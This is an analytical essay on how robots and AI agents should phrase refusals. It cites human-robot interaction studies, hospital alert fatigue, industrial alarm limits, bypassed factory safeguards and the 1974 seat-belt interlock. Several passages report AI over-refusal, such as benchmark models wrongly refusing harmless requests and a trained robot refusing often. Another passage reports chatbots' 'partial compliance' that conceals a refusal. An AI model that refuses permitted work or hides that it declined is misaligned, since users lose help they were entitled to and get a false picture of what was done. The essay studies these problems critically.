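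Ratings differed greatly between obeying a dangerous order and refusing it, but by only 0.09 between the two kinds of refusal. No robot in the survey gave a bare refusal, so the ratings don't measure what giving a reason or offering an alternative adds. Participants might have given "Cannot comply" a 6 as well, or rated a reply that named the limit even higher.

The simulation has a bare refusal among its seven possible actions, but its equations favour explanations from the start. At each step, the simulated person's trust changes as follows:

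new trust = (1 − leak) × old trust + bonus for a safe outcome − penalty for a violation + bonus for an explained refusal

Suppose the leak is 0.1, the bonus for an explained refusal is 0.08 and trust starts at 0.5. Ignoring the other terms, a bare refusal lowers trust to 0.45, while an explained one raises it to 0.53. A robot that refused at every step and explained why would move trust toward 0.8 (the bonus divided by the leak), even if every refusal was a mistake. The paper derives its coefficients from the survey, but every refusal in the survey included an explanation, so the effect of explaining can't be separated from the effect of refusing in the ratings.

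The robot learns by trial and error to maximise a numerical reward that includes extra terms for explaining, proposing an alternative, and refusing in an empathic or constructive style. The paper's finding that explanatory refusals help sustain trust is therefore partly an assumption of the model.

In one comparison, a trained robot refused 19.2 times per episode, and 78% of its refusals had good grounds by the benchmark's standard. A simpler robot, which followed a rule fitted to the survey, refused 10.8 times, with good grounds for 87%. Simulated trust was 0.98 for the trained robot and 0.52 for the simpler one. Some of that lead was justified, because the trained robot caused harm on 0.5% of risky commands and the simpler one on 24.9%. But 0.98 is far above the benchmark's balanced level of about 0.70.

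Another test doesn't isolate the benefit of proposing an alternative, because the researchers removed that option together with the robot's option to ask for clarification. Without either option, a combined score for refusing at the right times fell from 0.81 to 0.46, and harm on risky commands rose from 1.7% to 5.0%. In this simulation, asking for clarification halves the uncertainty in the robot's estimate of the risk, which would directly help it decide when to refuse. Proposing an alternative doesn't reduce that uncertainty, so removing clarification may account for most of both changes.

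### When the robot chooses the alternative itself

Some robots carry out an alternative without offering it first. In *REX*, Lee, Praveena and Mutlu (2024) studied how people react to household robots that do this and explain themselves afterwards. In one story, a user asks the robot to put groceries on the kitchen counter. Another member of the household is having the counter painted and has told the robot not to use it, so the robot puts the groceries on the table.

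The 162 online participants each read one of six stories in four versions. Lee and colleagues then sorted the participants' written answers by whether they found the robot's behaviour appropriate and its explanation helpful.

| Robot's behaviour | Behaviour appropriate | Explanation helpful |
|---|---|---|
| Does nothing and explains nothing | 24.6% | 13.5% |
| Takes an alternative action and gives the general type of conflict | 47.5% | 58% |
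| Takes an alternative action and gives the specific reason for the conflict | 67.9% | 83.3% |
| Takes an alternative action and gives the reasons for both the conflict and the alternative | 76.5% | 93.2% |

The improvement over doing nothing doesn't isolate the value of an alternative, because the robot that acted also explained the conflict, and no version had a robot that explained and then waited. Among the versions with an alternative, which differ in the explanation, giving the specific reason for the conflict raised approval of the robot's behaviour by about 20 percentage points, along with trust and satisfaction. One participant who had learned only that the request conflicted with existing rules asked, "but what rules? Why?" These results are good evidence for naming the constraint even when the robot has found another way to help.

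People also disliked some of the alternatives. In one story, a robot that was physically unable to walk the dogs opened the back door so they could play outside, and 65% of responses to its action called it inappropriate. Participants worried about burglars and the dogs running off. In another story, the robot couldn't go outside to pick flowers for the dining room, so it took them from a vase in the living room, which left the user with another vase to fill.

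Lee and colleagues followed this up with 24 people who interacted with a physical robot. Of the eight who considered safety risks, five thought the robot should not attempt its own solution in such cases, and participants wanted it to stop and inform them before doing anything else. Seven of the eight stressed the importance of detailed explanations. These numbers are small, but the preference makes sense because the dog owner knows about the hole in the fence or the neighbour's cat, and the robot may not have that information.

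A constructive refusal should therefore normally offer the alternative and wait for an answer. Research on self-driving cars lends this some support. In DBusiness' *Trust in Autonomous Cars Increases When Vehicles Explain Actions Before Executing*, the University of Michigan researcher Lionel Robert reports that explanations promoted trust only when the car gave them before acting. Explaining first also gives the owner a chance to tell the robot to keep the door shut.

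### Partial help that conceals the refusal

Chat users seem to prefer an even softer approach. In *Let Them Down Easy!*, Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025) had 480 people rate chatbot responses to requests that could be innocent or harmful, depending on a motive the researchers assigned. The responses ranged from flat refusal, which did worst, to full compliance. Partial compliance, the researchers' term for giving general information but leaving out anything the user could act on, had less than half the negative effect of a flat refusal on measures such as helpfulness and satisfaction.

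Two other results are less helpful to the case for alternatives. Refusals with a reason did slightly better than refusals that redirected the user to a safer topic, particularly on transparency. Partial compliance, as Zheng and colleagues define it, is deliberately vague and contains no explicit refusal, so users may have preferred it partly because they didn't realise the chatbot had turned them down.

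That would be a dangerous model for physical work. If a hospital robot is told to clear a corridor for a stretcher, moves two of the three trolleys, and leaves without mentioning that the third was too heavy, the staff would reasonably assume that the corridor was clear. Briggs and colleagues warn against robots that appear to accept a request and then don't carry it out, because people get a false idea of what the robot does and may lose trust when they find out.

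User ratings are also a poor guide to the quality of a refusal. Participants in the chat study preferred full compliance to every kind of refusal, even when playing someone with a malicious motive. A refusal often has to disappoint the person who asked, so a designer who maximised satisfaction would get a robot that refuses less.

### The limit behind the alternative

People who favour naming the constraint also reply that an alternative can hide the limit, so the user runs into it again. The dolly takes care of today's crate, but tomorrow the supervisor has ten more, weighing between 35 and 80 kg, and still doesn't know which ones the robot can lift. If the robot had said "I can lift 50 kg", the supervisor could sort them in advance instead of asking about each crate or sending for the dolly every time.

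Repeated refusals may also change what people think of the machine. *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (2026), a study of chat systems, suggests that users may see an occasional refusal as caution but frequent refusals as a sign of incompetence. A supervisor who knows the limit can avoid most later refusals.

Hiding the limit also makes mistakes harder to correct. If the robot reports that the crate weighs 60 kg, the supervisor can reply that someone left a toolbox on top of it. A supervisor who hears only that the lift is unsafe has nothing specific to question and may fetch a dolly for a crate the robot could have carried.

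The danger is greater when a request breaks more than one constraint. In *Stealing Is Wrong... and Too Hard to Pull Off Successfully*, Hanson, Briggs and colleagues imagine that Alice asks a robot to bring her Bob's backpack so that she can try to guess his laptop password. The robot's arms are too weak to carry the backpack, and helping her would also be wrong. If the robot mentions only its weak arms, Alice may conclude that it has no objection to the plan. A constructive refusal based on that reason would be worse, since the obvious alternative is to fetch a trolley. If the robot says only that helping would be wrong, she may overestimate what it can lift.

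Hanson and colleagues asked people to choose among replies to commands that varied in whether they were morally acceptable and whether the robot could physically carry them out, such as telling a small robot to push, drop or throw a cup of hot coffee at someone. They conclude that a robot should consistently give the moral reason for refusing, but that whether it should also give the physical one depends on the situation. A robot therefore has to check every constraint before it offers an alternative, not just the one that the alternative avoids.

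A robot can usually state the limit, the danger and an alternative together. "This crate weighs 60 kg and I can only lift 50, so I might drop it. I can bring a dolly" takes a few seconds to say. Choosing what to include matters more when there is time for only a few words. Briggs and colleagues expect refusals under time pressure to work only if they are brief, although they haven't tested this. The danger should come first when someone is about to put a hand into a machine. If someone is loading crates all afternoon, the robot should give the limit early, because that person will need it again within minutes. The supervisor may also need the dolly's load rating.

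## The case for saying less

The main argument for saying less is that people stop paying attention to repeated messages, and they stop sooner when the messages are long. A refusal that gives the weight, the limit, the danger and an alternative is useful the first time a supervisor hears it. By the tenth crate of the afternoon, the supervisor has probably stopped listening and may miss a refusal about something else. Long explanations also take time to read or hear, which people may not have in an emergency. A detailed reason can also reveal information that whoever runs the machine has good reason to keep private.

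### Why wrong refusals cause alert fatigue

*Clinical Decision Support Systems for Drug Allergy Checking* (Légat, Van Laere and colleagues, 2018) reviewed 69 articles on software that warns doctors about drug allergies. It notes that alert fatigue from repeatedly seeing one type of alert can spread to other types. If the same happens with robots, a supervisor tired of hearing about crate weights might also ignore a refusal about a person standing behind the robot.

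*Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) distinguishes two possible causes of alert fatigue. One is cognitive overload, where people have too much work and spend too much effort separating informative alerts from uninformative ones. The other is desensitization, where people stop reacting to an alert because they have seen it so often. Shorter messages should reduce overload, since there is less to read. They would do much less about desensitization, because shortening an alert doesn't make it relevant more often.

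Even a fairly accurate agent can be wrong most of the time when it refuses, because most requests are harmless. Suppose an agent receives 1,000 requests, 20 of them hazardous, and refuses 95% of the hazardous ones and 5% of the harmless ones. It makes 19 correct refusals (0.95 × 20) and 49 wrong ones (0.05 × 980). Only 19 of its 68 refusals, or 28%, are correct, however well it explains them.

| Hazardous requests per 1,000 | Hazardous requests caught | Harmless requests refused | Right refusals | Wrong refusals | Share of refusals that are right |
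|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 95% | 5% | 19 | 49 | 28% |
| 20 | 100% | 5% | 20 | 49 | 29% |
| 20 | 95% | 1% | 19 | 10 | 66% |
| 2 | 95% | 5% | 2 | 50 | 4% |

Catching every hazard barely raises the share of refusals that are correct, while cutting the rate of wrong refusals from 5% to 1% more than doubles it. The share also falls as the workplace gets safer. If managers keep a site safe enough that only 2 requests in 1,000 are hazardous, almost every refusal the staff see is a mistake.

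A user will learn this from experience. Someone who overrides the first-row agent's refusals without reading them is right 72% of the time and saves a few seconds on each request. But if the user overrides every refusal, all 20 hazardous requests go through instead of one.

The assumed catch rate of 95% is generous. In the main test by Yeke and colleagues, even the best model fell far short of it, and Gemini Robotics ER 1.6 Preview, a model built for planning robots' actions, abstained on only 16.5% of the instructions where it should have. Many of those instructions, though, were impossible or ambiguous rather than dangerous. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (Nakao and Takemoto, 2026) offers a closer comparison. It tested 72 language models controlling a simulated robot in a hospital room, giving each model 270 harmful instructions,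 such as ignoring an emergency alarm, and a harmless rewrite of each instruction. On average, the models' responses breached medical ethics for 54.4% of the harmful instructions, and the models wrongly refused 11.9% of the harmless ones, although 44 of the 72 refused fewer than 10%.

If an agent matched both averages, and every response without a breach counted as a refusal, then out of 1,000 requests it would refuse about 9 correctly and 117 wrongly, so only 7% of its refusals would be correct. This estimate is probably too pessimistic for ordinary work, because a close rewrite of a harmful instruction is harder to judge than a request for a glass of water. Nakao and Takemoto also switched off extended reasoning in nearly all the models, the newest of which date from April 2026.

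### Override rates in hospitals

Medication software provides the most evidence on how people respond to frequent interruptions. Many of its alerts are soft stops, which require the doctor to do something before the order can go ahead. This makes them more similar to a robot's refusal than plant alarms are.

Doctors override most of these alerts. Légat and colleagues cite a study of two large academic medical centres where overrides of drug-allergy alerts rose from 83.3% in 2004 to 87.6% in 2013. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* (Masud, Cimino and Colicchio, 2026) reports a higher rate at the University of Alabama at Birmingham's hospital, where prescribers overrode 98.9% of 101,492 drug-allergy alerts in 2023. These alerts were fairly specific, since each listed the reaction on the patient's record. Yet prescribers overrode 98.5% of the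 alerts about potentially life-threatening reactions, compared with 98.9% of the others. The content of the message affected their decisions very rarely, if at all.

The override rate can be much lower. In *Alert Override Patterns With a Medication Clinical Decision Support System*, Yoo, Lee and colleagues (2020) report that doctors in a Seoul emergency department overrode 63.8% of 102,887 medication alerts from July 2016 to December 2017. The software displayed its messages inside the order form without interrupting the doctor, and an override generally meant that the doctor left the order unchanged. Doctors overrode 57% of alerts for the most severely ill patients and 69% for the least ill, so they were apparently still paying some attention.

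People who override a high proportion of alerts may still be paying attention to them. *Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity* (2026) lists duplicate messages, known exceptions and justified clinical decisions as possible reasons for an override. In Alabama, only 9.7% of the alerts concerned the exact drug on the patient's allergy list, and the rest concerned related drugs. In 70% of cases the patient had taken the prescribed drug before, and in 52% they had taken it after the allergy was recorded, so most of those overrides were probably sensible.

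Even when doctors override alerts more often as they see more of them, the overrides can be reasonable. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* (2025) found that each additional alert made an override more likely. But the software also issued alerts for refills, so doctors were often overriding a warning about a drug the patient was already taking without trouble.

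However, Masud and colleagues also suspect "automatism", a habit of overriding without thinking. Doctors at the hospital told them informally that they often expect a false alert and pick any reason from the menu to get past it. The habit may well start with sensible overrides, since a doctor who has been right to dismiss the last fifty alerts has little reason to study the next one, even if it is important.

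The problem may come from relatively few messages. Al Wahsh, Juskewitch and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts*, examined about 1,500 kinds of interruptive alert at the Mayo Clinic from January to June 2023, excluding alerts about drug interactions and allergies. Eleven kinds accounted for nearly half of all overrides. Staff overrode these about 95% of the time, compared with 75% for the rest. The worst of them warned doctors that nobody had verified the patient's home medications. The message was true and specific, but it often reached the wrong person at the wrong time, because the doctor had opened the list before the pharmacist had finished with it.

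Timing was also a complaint in *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* (2026), an interview study. One clinician described dismissing a prompt to update a patient's resuscitation status because it appeared when the clinician opened the chart to do something else. A robot's refusal is better timed because it responds to a request and concerns what the person is trying to do at that moment.

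*Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults* (2026) reviewed 48 studies that examined alerts from wearable monitors, and 30 reported mainly negative effects. In some hospitals, nurses were so exhausted by the alarms that staff deliberately disabled or avoided them rather than just overriding them.

### Limits on industrial alarms

The process industries have set numerical limits on how often a machine should alert people. The IChemE Safety Centre's *Lead Process Safety Metrics Alarm Rationalisation* (2021) collects these limits from the main alarm standards and guides. One of those guides, *Alarm Systems* by the Engineering Equipment and Materials Users Association (EEMUA), reached its fourth edition in 2024.

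| Alarms per operator | Rating in the 2021 guidance |
|---|---|
| About 1 in ten minutes, on average | Target |
| About 2 in ten minutes, on average | Sub-optimal |
| More than 2 in ten minutes, on average | Poor |
| More than 10 in any ten minutes | Flood, until the rate drops below 5 |

At the target alarm rate, an operator has about ten minutes to assess a problem, correct it and see the plant respond. The refinery near Toledo averaged more than 50 alarms every ten minutes before its fire. The IChemE Safety Centre warns that when the rate is too high even though the plant is stable, operators stop believing the alarms and get into the habit of ignoring them.

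Limiting how often an agent refuses would not be enough. If a supervisor gives the agent in the first row of the arithmetic 100 requests an hour, it will refuse about seven, which is close to the target for alarms, but about five of those refusals will be wrong. *Why is alarm management an issue?*, from the UK's safety regulator, HSE, sets a more relevant requirement: no alarm should sound unless it matters to the operator and calls for a response worked out in advance. Better wording can tell the supervisor how to respond to a refusal, but it can't make a wrong refusal useful.

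### Do explanations still help when refusals are frequent?

Mahjabin Nahar and colleagues tested this in *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, using a simulated chat system. The 599 participants each read 18 general-knowledge questions and rated the system's responses in February 2026. One group saw no refusals. The other four groups saw two or four refusals, with or without an explanation. In the unexplained version, the system stated in one sentence that it was unable to answer. In the explained version, it added that it had not found enough relevant information, or that the information it found was conflicting.

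Average satisfaction with the refusals, on a scale from 1 to 5, was as follows:

| Refusals in 18 responses | Without an explanation | With an explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.23 | 1.91 |
| 4 | 1.24 | 1.41 |

Explanations clearly helped when refusals were infrequent, but the smaller increase when refusals were frequent was not statistically significant. This gives some support for saying less, since a designer can't rely on explanations to make up for an agent that refuses too often.

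The result may not carry over to robots, though. The study used a chat about general knowledge, and no physical task depended on the answers. The reasons concerned missing or conflicting information, not a rule or a physical limit, and they gave people nothing to check or fix. By contrast, a supervisor can split the load if a robot says that it weighs 60 kg and the robot can lift only 50. The repeated wording may also have been part of the problem, because people who saw two explained refusals read each reason once, while those who saw four read each reason twice.

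In an exploratory measure after the session, people who had received explanations viewed AI refusals in general less negatively, and the study found no significant evidence that this depended on how often the system refused. Overall ratings of the system were about the same in all five groups, although Nahar and colleagues had thought that frequent refusals might make it seem incapable.

As in the earlier chat study, satisfaction was a poor guide to quality. Participants were more satisfied with false answers than with refusals, even though they rated the false answers as less accurate than the true ones.

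### Seconds in an emergency

*Exploring the Effect of Explanations during Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation* (Nayyar, Zoloty and colleagues, 2020) is the best test of the time argument. Online participants followed a guide robot through a simulated office. The robot first led them to a meeting room by an obviously bad route, which included a figure of eight around some cubicles. When an emergency then began, a crowd ran one way and the robot pointed the other. The researchers varied the robot's message and recorded whom participants followed.

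| Robot's message | Participants who followed the robot |
|---|---|
| None (from an earlier experiment) | 12% |
| Asks them to follow | 22% |
| Adds "because I am a robot" | 25% |
| Adds "because I am an emergency robot" | 32% |
| Adds "because I know the closest exit" | 44% |

A second experiment compared the message about the closest exit with a much longer one. The long version explained that there was an emergency elsewhere in the building, that the robot knew where it was, and that the robot had learned all the exits and could use its camera to find the nearest clear one. It did not lead more people to follow the robot (39%, against 42% for the short message), and it added 7.47 seconds to the evacuation, a substantial delay given that average evacuation times in the first experiment were between 30 and 37 seconds. The published statistics for the delay are inconsistent, because the test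 value given corresponds to a probability of about 0.05, not the reported 0.004. Still, a message several times as long would probably take longer to read.

These results favour a short message, but the short message that succeeded gave a reason, and it did significantly better than the request with no reason. The experiment therefore supports cutting the supporting detail but keeping the reason.

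The result for "because I am a robot" is a bigger problem for anyone who wants robots to explain themselves. That reason tells people nothing they couldn't already see. Slightly more people followed the robot when it gave this reason than when it made the plain request, though the difference could easily be chance. But Nayyar and colleagues cite earlier research in which people complied with requests that only sounded as though they contained a reason. If that holds for refusals, a designer could get people to accept them with an empty phrase such as "for safety reasons", and people would be just as likely to accept a wrong refusal as a right one.

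The robot in the study was also asking people to do something, not refusing, and nobody was in danger. The researchers postponed their planned physical experiments because of COVID-19. They later ran physical evacuations with 14 people, but *Learning Evacuee Models from Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation Experiments* (Nayyar, Paik and colleagues, 2023) uses them to model how evacuees move, not to compare messages.

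How much people want to hear may depend on the situation. In *More Than Trust*, Weerawardhana, Akintunde and colleagues (2024) asked 50 people to rank statements that might persuade them to obey an unfamiliar robot. In a fire scenario, the most common first choice was a repeat of the robot's instruction, and participants' comments stressed brevity. When the robot asked for their identity card, the most common first choice was background on how it had selected people. But only 12 of the 50 ranked the repeated instruction first in the fire scenario, and the researchers found no statistically significant evidence that the scenario changed people's preferences.

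### A short message can still name the constraint

People who favour naming the constraint can accept most of this, because a short message can still be specific. "Crate 60 kg, limit 50" is five words and gives the supervisor more information than the ten-word "I am unable to perform this action for safety reasons". The Therac-25's "Malfunction 54" was shorter than either, but its brevity did not help keep operators alert.

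A specific message also helps people recognise wrong refusals, while a bare refusal gives them no way to tell which ones are wrong. If the robot reports a weight of 60 kg for a plainly empty box, the supervisor can tell at once that the scale is faulty. The 28% figure doesn't include this benefit, because it is the chance that a refusal is right before the user knows anything about it. Suppose the stated reasons let people recognise 40 of the 49 wrong refusals. Of the 28 refusals left, 19 are right, which is 68%. The number 40 is invented, and the benefit depends on people still reading the messages, which the Alabama figures give reason to doubt.

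The agent can also say less as people learn. Khanna, Yadollahi and colleagues (2023), in *Effects of Explanation Strategies to Resolve Failures in Human-Robot Collaboration*, had 55 people work with a real robot to fill a shelf over four rounds. The robot could not handle some of the objects and asked for help. Its short message gave only the action it couldn't do and the help it needed. Its full message added what it had done so far and why it had to stop, for example because the place on the shelf was out of its reach. People who missed that reason tended to put the object on the upper shelf when it belonged on the lower one.

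In each of the last two rounds, 8 of the 11 people who always got the full message solved this problem, compared with 2 of the 11 who always got the short one. A third group got the full message in the first round and the short one afterwards, and 4 of its 11 members succeeded in one of the last two rounds and 7 in the other. Khanna and colleagues consider this comparable to giving the full message every time, but groups of 11 are too small to rule out a sizeable difference. For another group, the robot shortened its message round by round until it only gestured and shook its head, and performance dropped once the robot stopped speaking.

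One result goes against naming the constraint. In the first round, the robot also had an object it could not carry. Of the 11 people who heard only that it couldn't carry the object, 9 solved the problem. When the robot added that the object was too heavy for its arm, 6 of 11 did, and they took longer. With the full message, 32 of 33 succeeded. The difference between 9 and 6 could be chance, and the request also changed from an instruction ("Carry it for me") to a question. Still, the result suggests that a reason may not help if the person is left unsure what to do next.

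A sensible approach is for the robot to give the constraint and its value in the first message and the rest when someone asks. For the crate, the first message would be "60 kg, limit 50." If the supervisor asks why the limit is 50, the robot can explain that a heavier load might fall, and if asked what else would work, it can suggest the dolly or two smaller loads. This spares a warehouse worker who has heard the explanation all week, and a new colleague can still ask for it. The robot should give a fuller message when the constraint is new, because that is when a tired listener is most likely to assume the problem is weight again.

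Giving detail only on request fails when people don't ask, either because they are sure the valve is broken or because they are running from a fire and have no time. The first message therefore has to include whatever is most likely to change the person's mind. At Illiopolis, that would have been "D310: 70 psi", without the 10 psi threshold or the history of the interlock.

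## The case for changing the constraint instead of the message

A supervisor who has heard "60 kg, limit 50" all week knows why the robot won't lift the crate. If the only dolly is at the far end of the warehouse, the supervisor may still look for a way round the limit to avoid fetching it, however well the robot words its refusal. Researchers in machine safety make the same point about industrial equipment. They think people who bypass a safeguard usually know what it does and bypass it because the work is faster or easier without it. The remedy is then to redesign the task or the safeguard so that nobody gains much from a bypass.

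Ralf Apfeld, a German machine-safety researcher, makes this case in KANBrief's *Machine safety* (2012). He argues that if a safeguard obstructs the work, the manufacturer can foresee that people will defeat it, and European law already requires manufacturers to consider foreseeable misuse.

### Bypassed safeguards in German factories

Apfeld was also the lead author of the main study behind this argument, *Manipulation von Schutzeinrichtungen an Maschinen* (Apfeld, Huelke and colleagues, 2006). It reports two surveys of metalworking companies for the German accident insurers. The first surveyed 940 people, about 65% of them inspectors or safety specialists. On average, they estimated that staff had bypassed almost 37% of protective devices, permanently or temporarily. The companies' own safety specialists put the share at just under a third.

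Later accounts differ on what the 37% refers to. A press release from DGUV, the umbrella body of the accident insurers, applies it to machines. KANBrief applies it to protective devices, which is correct because the original report does too. The difference can be large because a machine often has several devices. Suppose ten machines have three guards each and staff have bypassed 11 of the 30 guards, or about 37%. Those 11 guards could all be on four machines, or every machine could have at least one bypassed guard. The figure is also an average of people's estimates, not a count of devices.

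For the second survey, inspectors on routine visits filled in a detailed questionnaire when they found a bypassed safeguard or staff pointed one out, which produced 202 cases. These cases can't show how common bypassing is and probably overrepresent conspicuous bypasses, but the operators could explain what they gained. About a quarter mentioned faster work or higher output, and about as many wanted a better view of what the machine was doing. In roughly 9% of cases, the work required the bypass. The machines were not especially old, since 58% dated from 1995 or later. In 19 cases, the manufacturer's own service or installation staff had shown people how to bypass the safeguard, which suggests the problem was not a lack of information on the panel.

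Almost 90% of the operators knew they were working on a bypassed machine. This is not quite the same as knowing why a machine stops, but anyone who disables a guard's interlock has presumably worked out that the guard was stopping the machine.

Many operators, however, did not think the bypass was dangerous. On a scale from 1 to 6, they rated the danger at 2.53 on average, while inspectors and safety specialists rated it at 4.23. Apfeld and colleagues attribute the operators' low ratings to experience, because people who have done something a thousand times without an accident come to believe that an accident never happens. They recommend training that addresses this directly. An on-screen message stating the danger could also help, but it would have to overcome a belief formed over years of work without an accident.

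Among machines whose safeguards people had bypassed for automatic running or for setting up, about 30 to 40% offered no safe way to do the job. When a machine moves only with its door shut and has a poor window, an operator who has to watch the tool approach the metal learns nothing from the message "door open". The other 60 to 70% are harder for this position to explain, because people bypassed the safeguard even though a safe method existed. Apfeld blames poor ergonomics, mainly restricted views and slower work. But only 60% of operators had demonstrably received instruction, so some may not have known about the safe method, and a refusal that pointed them to it might have helped.

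### The later survey and the role of managers

The insurers' research institute surveyed safety specialists again between late 2019 and summer 2022, this time across all industries. According to DGUV's *Current figures on the defeating of safeguards*, the 839 respondents estimated that people had defeated safeguards on 27.2% of machines, 17.2% temporarily and 10% permanently. The 27.2% isn't comparable with the earlier 37%, which was for devices and covered only metalworking. For wood and metalworking companies, the later estimate was 39.6% of machines. Most respondents thought bypassing had declined over the previous ten years.

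Respondents most often associated bypassing with finding and clearing faults (63.3%), setting up (52.1%) and repair (51.1%), jobs in which someone needs to get close to the machine or see it move. More respondents reported that people frequently or permanently defeated movable guards (45.4%) than reported the same of devices such as light barriers (14.9%), which stop the machine when someone reaches in. DGUV notes that people generally find these devices less of a hindrance. That fits the case for redesign, but light barriers are also harder to bypass, and the survey can't separate the two explanations.

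Half of the respondents (50.7%) knew of a case in which a superior was aware of the bypass. Where managers tolerated bypassing, respondents estimated that it affected 33% of machines, compared with 22.9% elsewhere. The accident rate was 36.8% where bypassing was tolerated and 17.9% elsewhere. These figures are apparently the shares of respondents who reported that a bypass had ever caused an accident. EUROGIP, a French body that follows occupational risks in Europe, summarized the survey in *GERMANY* (2022). The summary describes the link between tolerance and accidents as statistically significant and puts injuries from bypassing at about 10,000 a year.

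The link doesn't prove that tolerance causes accidents. The same person reported both, and managers at a company with more bypassed machines have more chances to find out about one. Tolerance and bypassing were also both more common in small companies than in large ones. Still, managers plausibly have a strong influence, because they set production targets. An operator who has to keep a line running has a motive to bypass the guard whatever the panel displays.

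A British study reached similar conclusions about computer-controlled machine tools, which cut metal automatically behind an interlocked guard. HSE's *Identifying the human factors associated with the defeating of interlocks* found that managers, supervisors and operators all considered bypassing the interlocks normal. They associated it with setting up, testing a new program, clearing away metal shavings and smoothing rough edges. The researchers sorted the influences on operators into predisposing, enabling and reinforcing ones. Predisposing influences usually means what people already know and believe, enabling influences what makes the behaviour possible or easy, and reinforcing influences what rewards it afterwards. For example, an operator may think the guard is unnecessary, find it easy to defeat, and then finish early without complaint from the manager.

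A message at the moment of refusal mostly affects what people know and believe, and has little effect on the other two kinds of influence. *Why CNC machine operatives defeat guard interlocks*, a summary of the research, lists remedies that include windows that resist damage and cameras that show the cutting. HSE warns that the study was small and may not represent the whole British engineering industry.

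### Measuring the incentive to bypass

Designers can estimate how tempting a bypass will be before anyone uses the machine. The insurers' research institute developed a method for this that became part of ISO 14119, the standard on interlocking devices. The third and current edition replaced the 2013 one in September 2024. The European version followed in 2025 and was amended in 2026.

DGUV's *MaSeM*, a free web application, takes users through the assessment:

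1. List the machine's operating modes and protective devices, and every task people do in the area that each device protects.
2. For each task, ask whether the operating mode permits it and whether people can do it without defeating the safeguard.
3. Rate what they would gain from a bypass, such as higher output or a better view.
4. Use the answers to find the incentive, then reduce it by changing the design or adding a suitable operating mode.

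If the answer to the questions in the second step is no, DGUV considers the machine unsafe, however small the benefits of a bypass are. For the third step, *Stop manipulation*, a poster from the safety equipment maker Pilz, gives the standard's scale as 0 for no benefit, + for a minor benefit and ++ for a substantial one.

A hypothetical packing line jams 12 times in a shift. An operator needs 20 seconds to pull out a crushed box, but opening the gate stops the whole line, which then takes four minutes to restart. Clearing the jams takes 4 minutes per shift and restarting takes 48. To find out why the boxes keep jamming, someone also has to watch the line up close while it moves, but the line can't run with the gate open.

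| Task | Permitted in an existing mode? | Possible with the safeguard on? | Time gained by bypassing | Better view from bypassing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pull out a crushed box | Yes | Yes | ++ | 0 |
| Watch where the boxes catch | No | No | + | ++ |
| Grease the bearings after the shift | Yes | Yes | 0 | 0 |

Greasing gives nobody a reason to bypass the gate. The operator can pull out a box with the safeguard on, but could save most of an hour per shift without it. Watching the boxes fails the second step, so the line needs a new operating mode, such as one in which the belt creeps forward only while a trained person holds down a control. If the designer also makes the gate stop only the jammed section, and that section restarts in 30 seconds, the restarts take 6 minutes per shift instead of 48. A panel that reads "Gate 3 open, line stopped" names the constraint but saves none of this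 time. Fixing the cause of the jams would further reduce the incentive to bypass the gate.

*Testing and Improving an ISO 14119-Inspired Tool to Prevent Bypassing Safeguards* reports a similar case from a real workplace. Safety staff at four companies used a longer checklist of 72 possible incentives to bypass a safeguard. One company had a conveyor inside an interlocked enclosure. For clearing a jam, the assessors identified 45 incentives and rated the probability of a bypass as high. For the weekly cleaning, they identified 22 and rated it as moderate. Both jobs involved the same enclosure, so a message naming it would have been the same for each.

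The 45 incentives included not knowing the hazards and underestimating the risk, so lack of information was also part of the problem. The ratings are judgements rather than counts of actual bypasses. The researchers recommend including operators in the assessment, because safety staff who don't run the machine may misjudge the benefit of a bypass.

### The seat-belt interlock of 1974

The reason for a machine's refusal has seldom been as obvious as in American cars of the 1974 model year. From August 15, 1973, federal rules required an interlock in new cars that lacked automatic protection such as airbags. The interlock kept the engine from starting until the driver and any front-seat passenger had fastened their seat belts. Drivers could satisfy this constraint in seconds.

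The interlock worked well at first. The Transportation Research Board's *Buckling Up* (2004) describes a study in which observers at 138 sites found 59% of drivers wearing belts in 1974 cars, compared with 28% in 1973 cars, which had only a buzzer and a light. A survey in 19 cities found 67% in the 1974 cars and 28% in the 1973 cars. Belt use then declined as many motorists disconnected or bypassed the interlock.

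The Board does not report how many did so. But if 59% of drivers were wearing belts, the other 41% were driving without one in a car designed to prevent that, and they include everyone who had defeated the interlock, whether for one trip or permanently. In an earlier trial with rental cars, a third of drivers said they would disconnect such a system in their own car. Drivers who had only a buzzer said this too, so the objection was not just to the car's refusal to start.

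Many drivers found the interlock intrusive. It applied even when someone only wanted to idle the engine or move the car a short distance. The Day's *Seat belt interlocks can increase restraint use, IIHS finds* reports that the sensor in the passenger seat could also register luggage or a bag of groceries as a person. That might well have puzzled a driver, and a message such as "passenger belt unfastened" would have revealed the error, but the driver would still have needed a better sensor.

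After many complaints, Congress ended the requirement in October 1974. The new law barred the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator, from requiring interlocks, or buzzers that sounded for more than eight seconds. It also allowed owners and dealers to remove interlocks already installed. The ban on requiring interlocks was still in force when NHTSA published *Technical Approaches To Increase Seat Belt Use* in 2020.

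The repeal is also a warning to people who favour changing the constraint, because a designer can always eliminate bypassing by removing the safeguard. The regulator replaced the interlock with a reminder lasting four to eight seconds, which annoyed hardly anyone and achieved very little. In a test with rental cars in Phoenix, 13.1% of drivers with the reminder wore lap and shoulder belts, compared with 12.8% of drivers without one.

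Later designs still put some pressure on drivers but were easier to tolerate. NHTSA describes a device that delayed shifting into gear by about eight seconds if the driver was unbelted. Among 101 commercial drivers, average belt use rose by 37 to 40% relative to a standard reminder, although some drivers still resented having to buckle up for very short trips. Another device made the accelerator pedal harder to press once an unbelted driver went above 25 miles per hour, though the driver could override it by pressing harder. In a pilot study, all seven drivers wore their belts on every trip.

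Seven drivers are too few to settle anything, but the pedal is a good example of a better-chosen constraint. It did not interfere when people moved a van across a car park, but it became a nuisance at the speeds where a belt matters most. The researchers had explained and demonstrated the pedal beforehand, and the drivers considered this important to their acceptance of it, so the redesigned constraint still needed an explanation.

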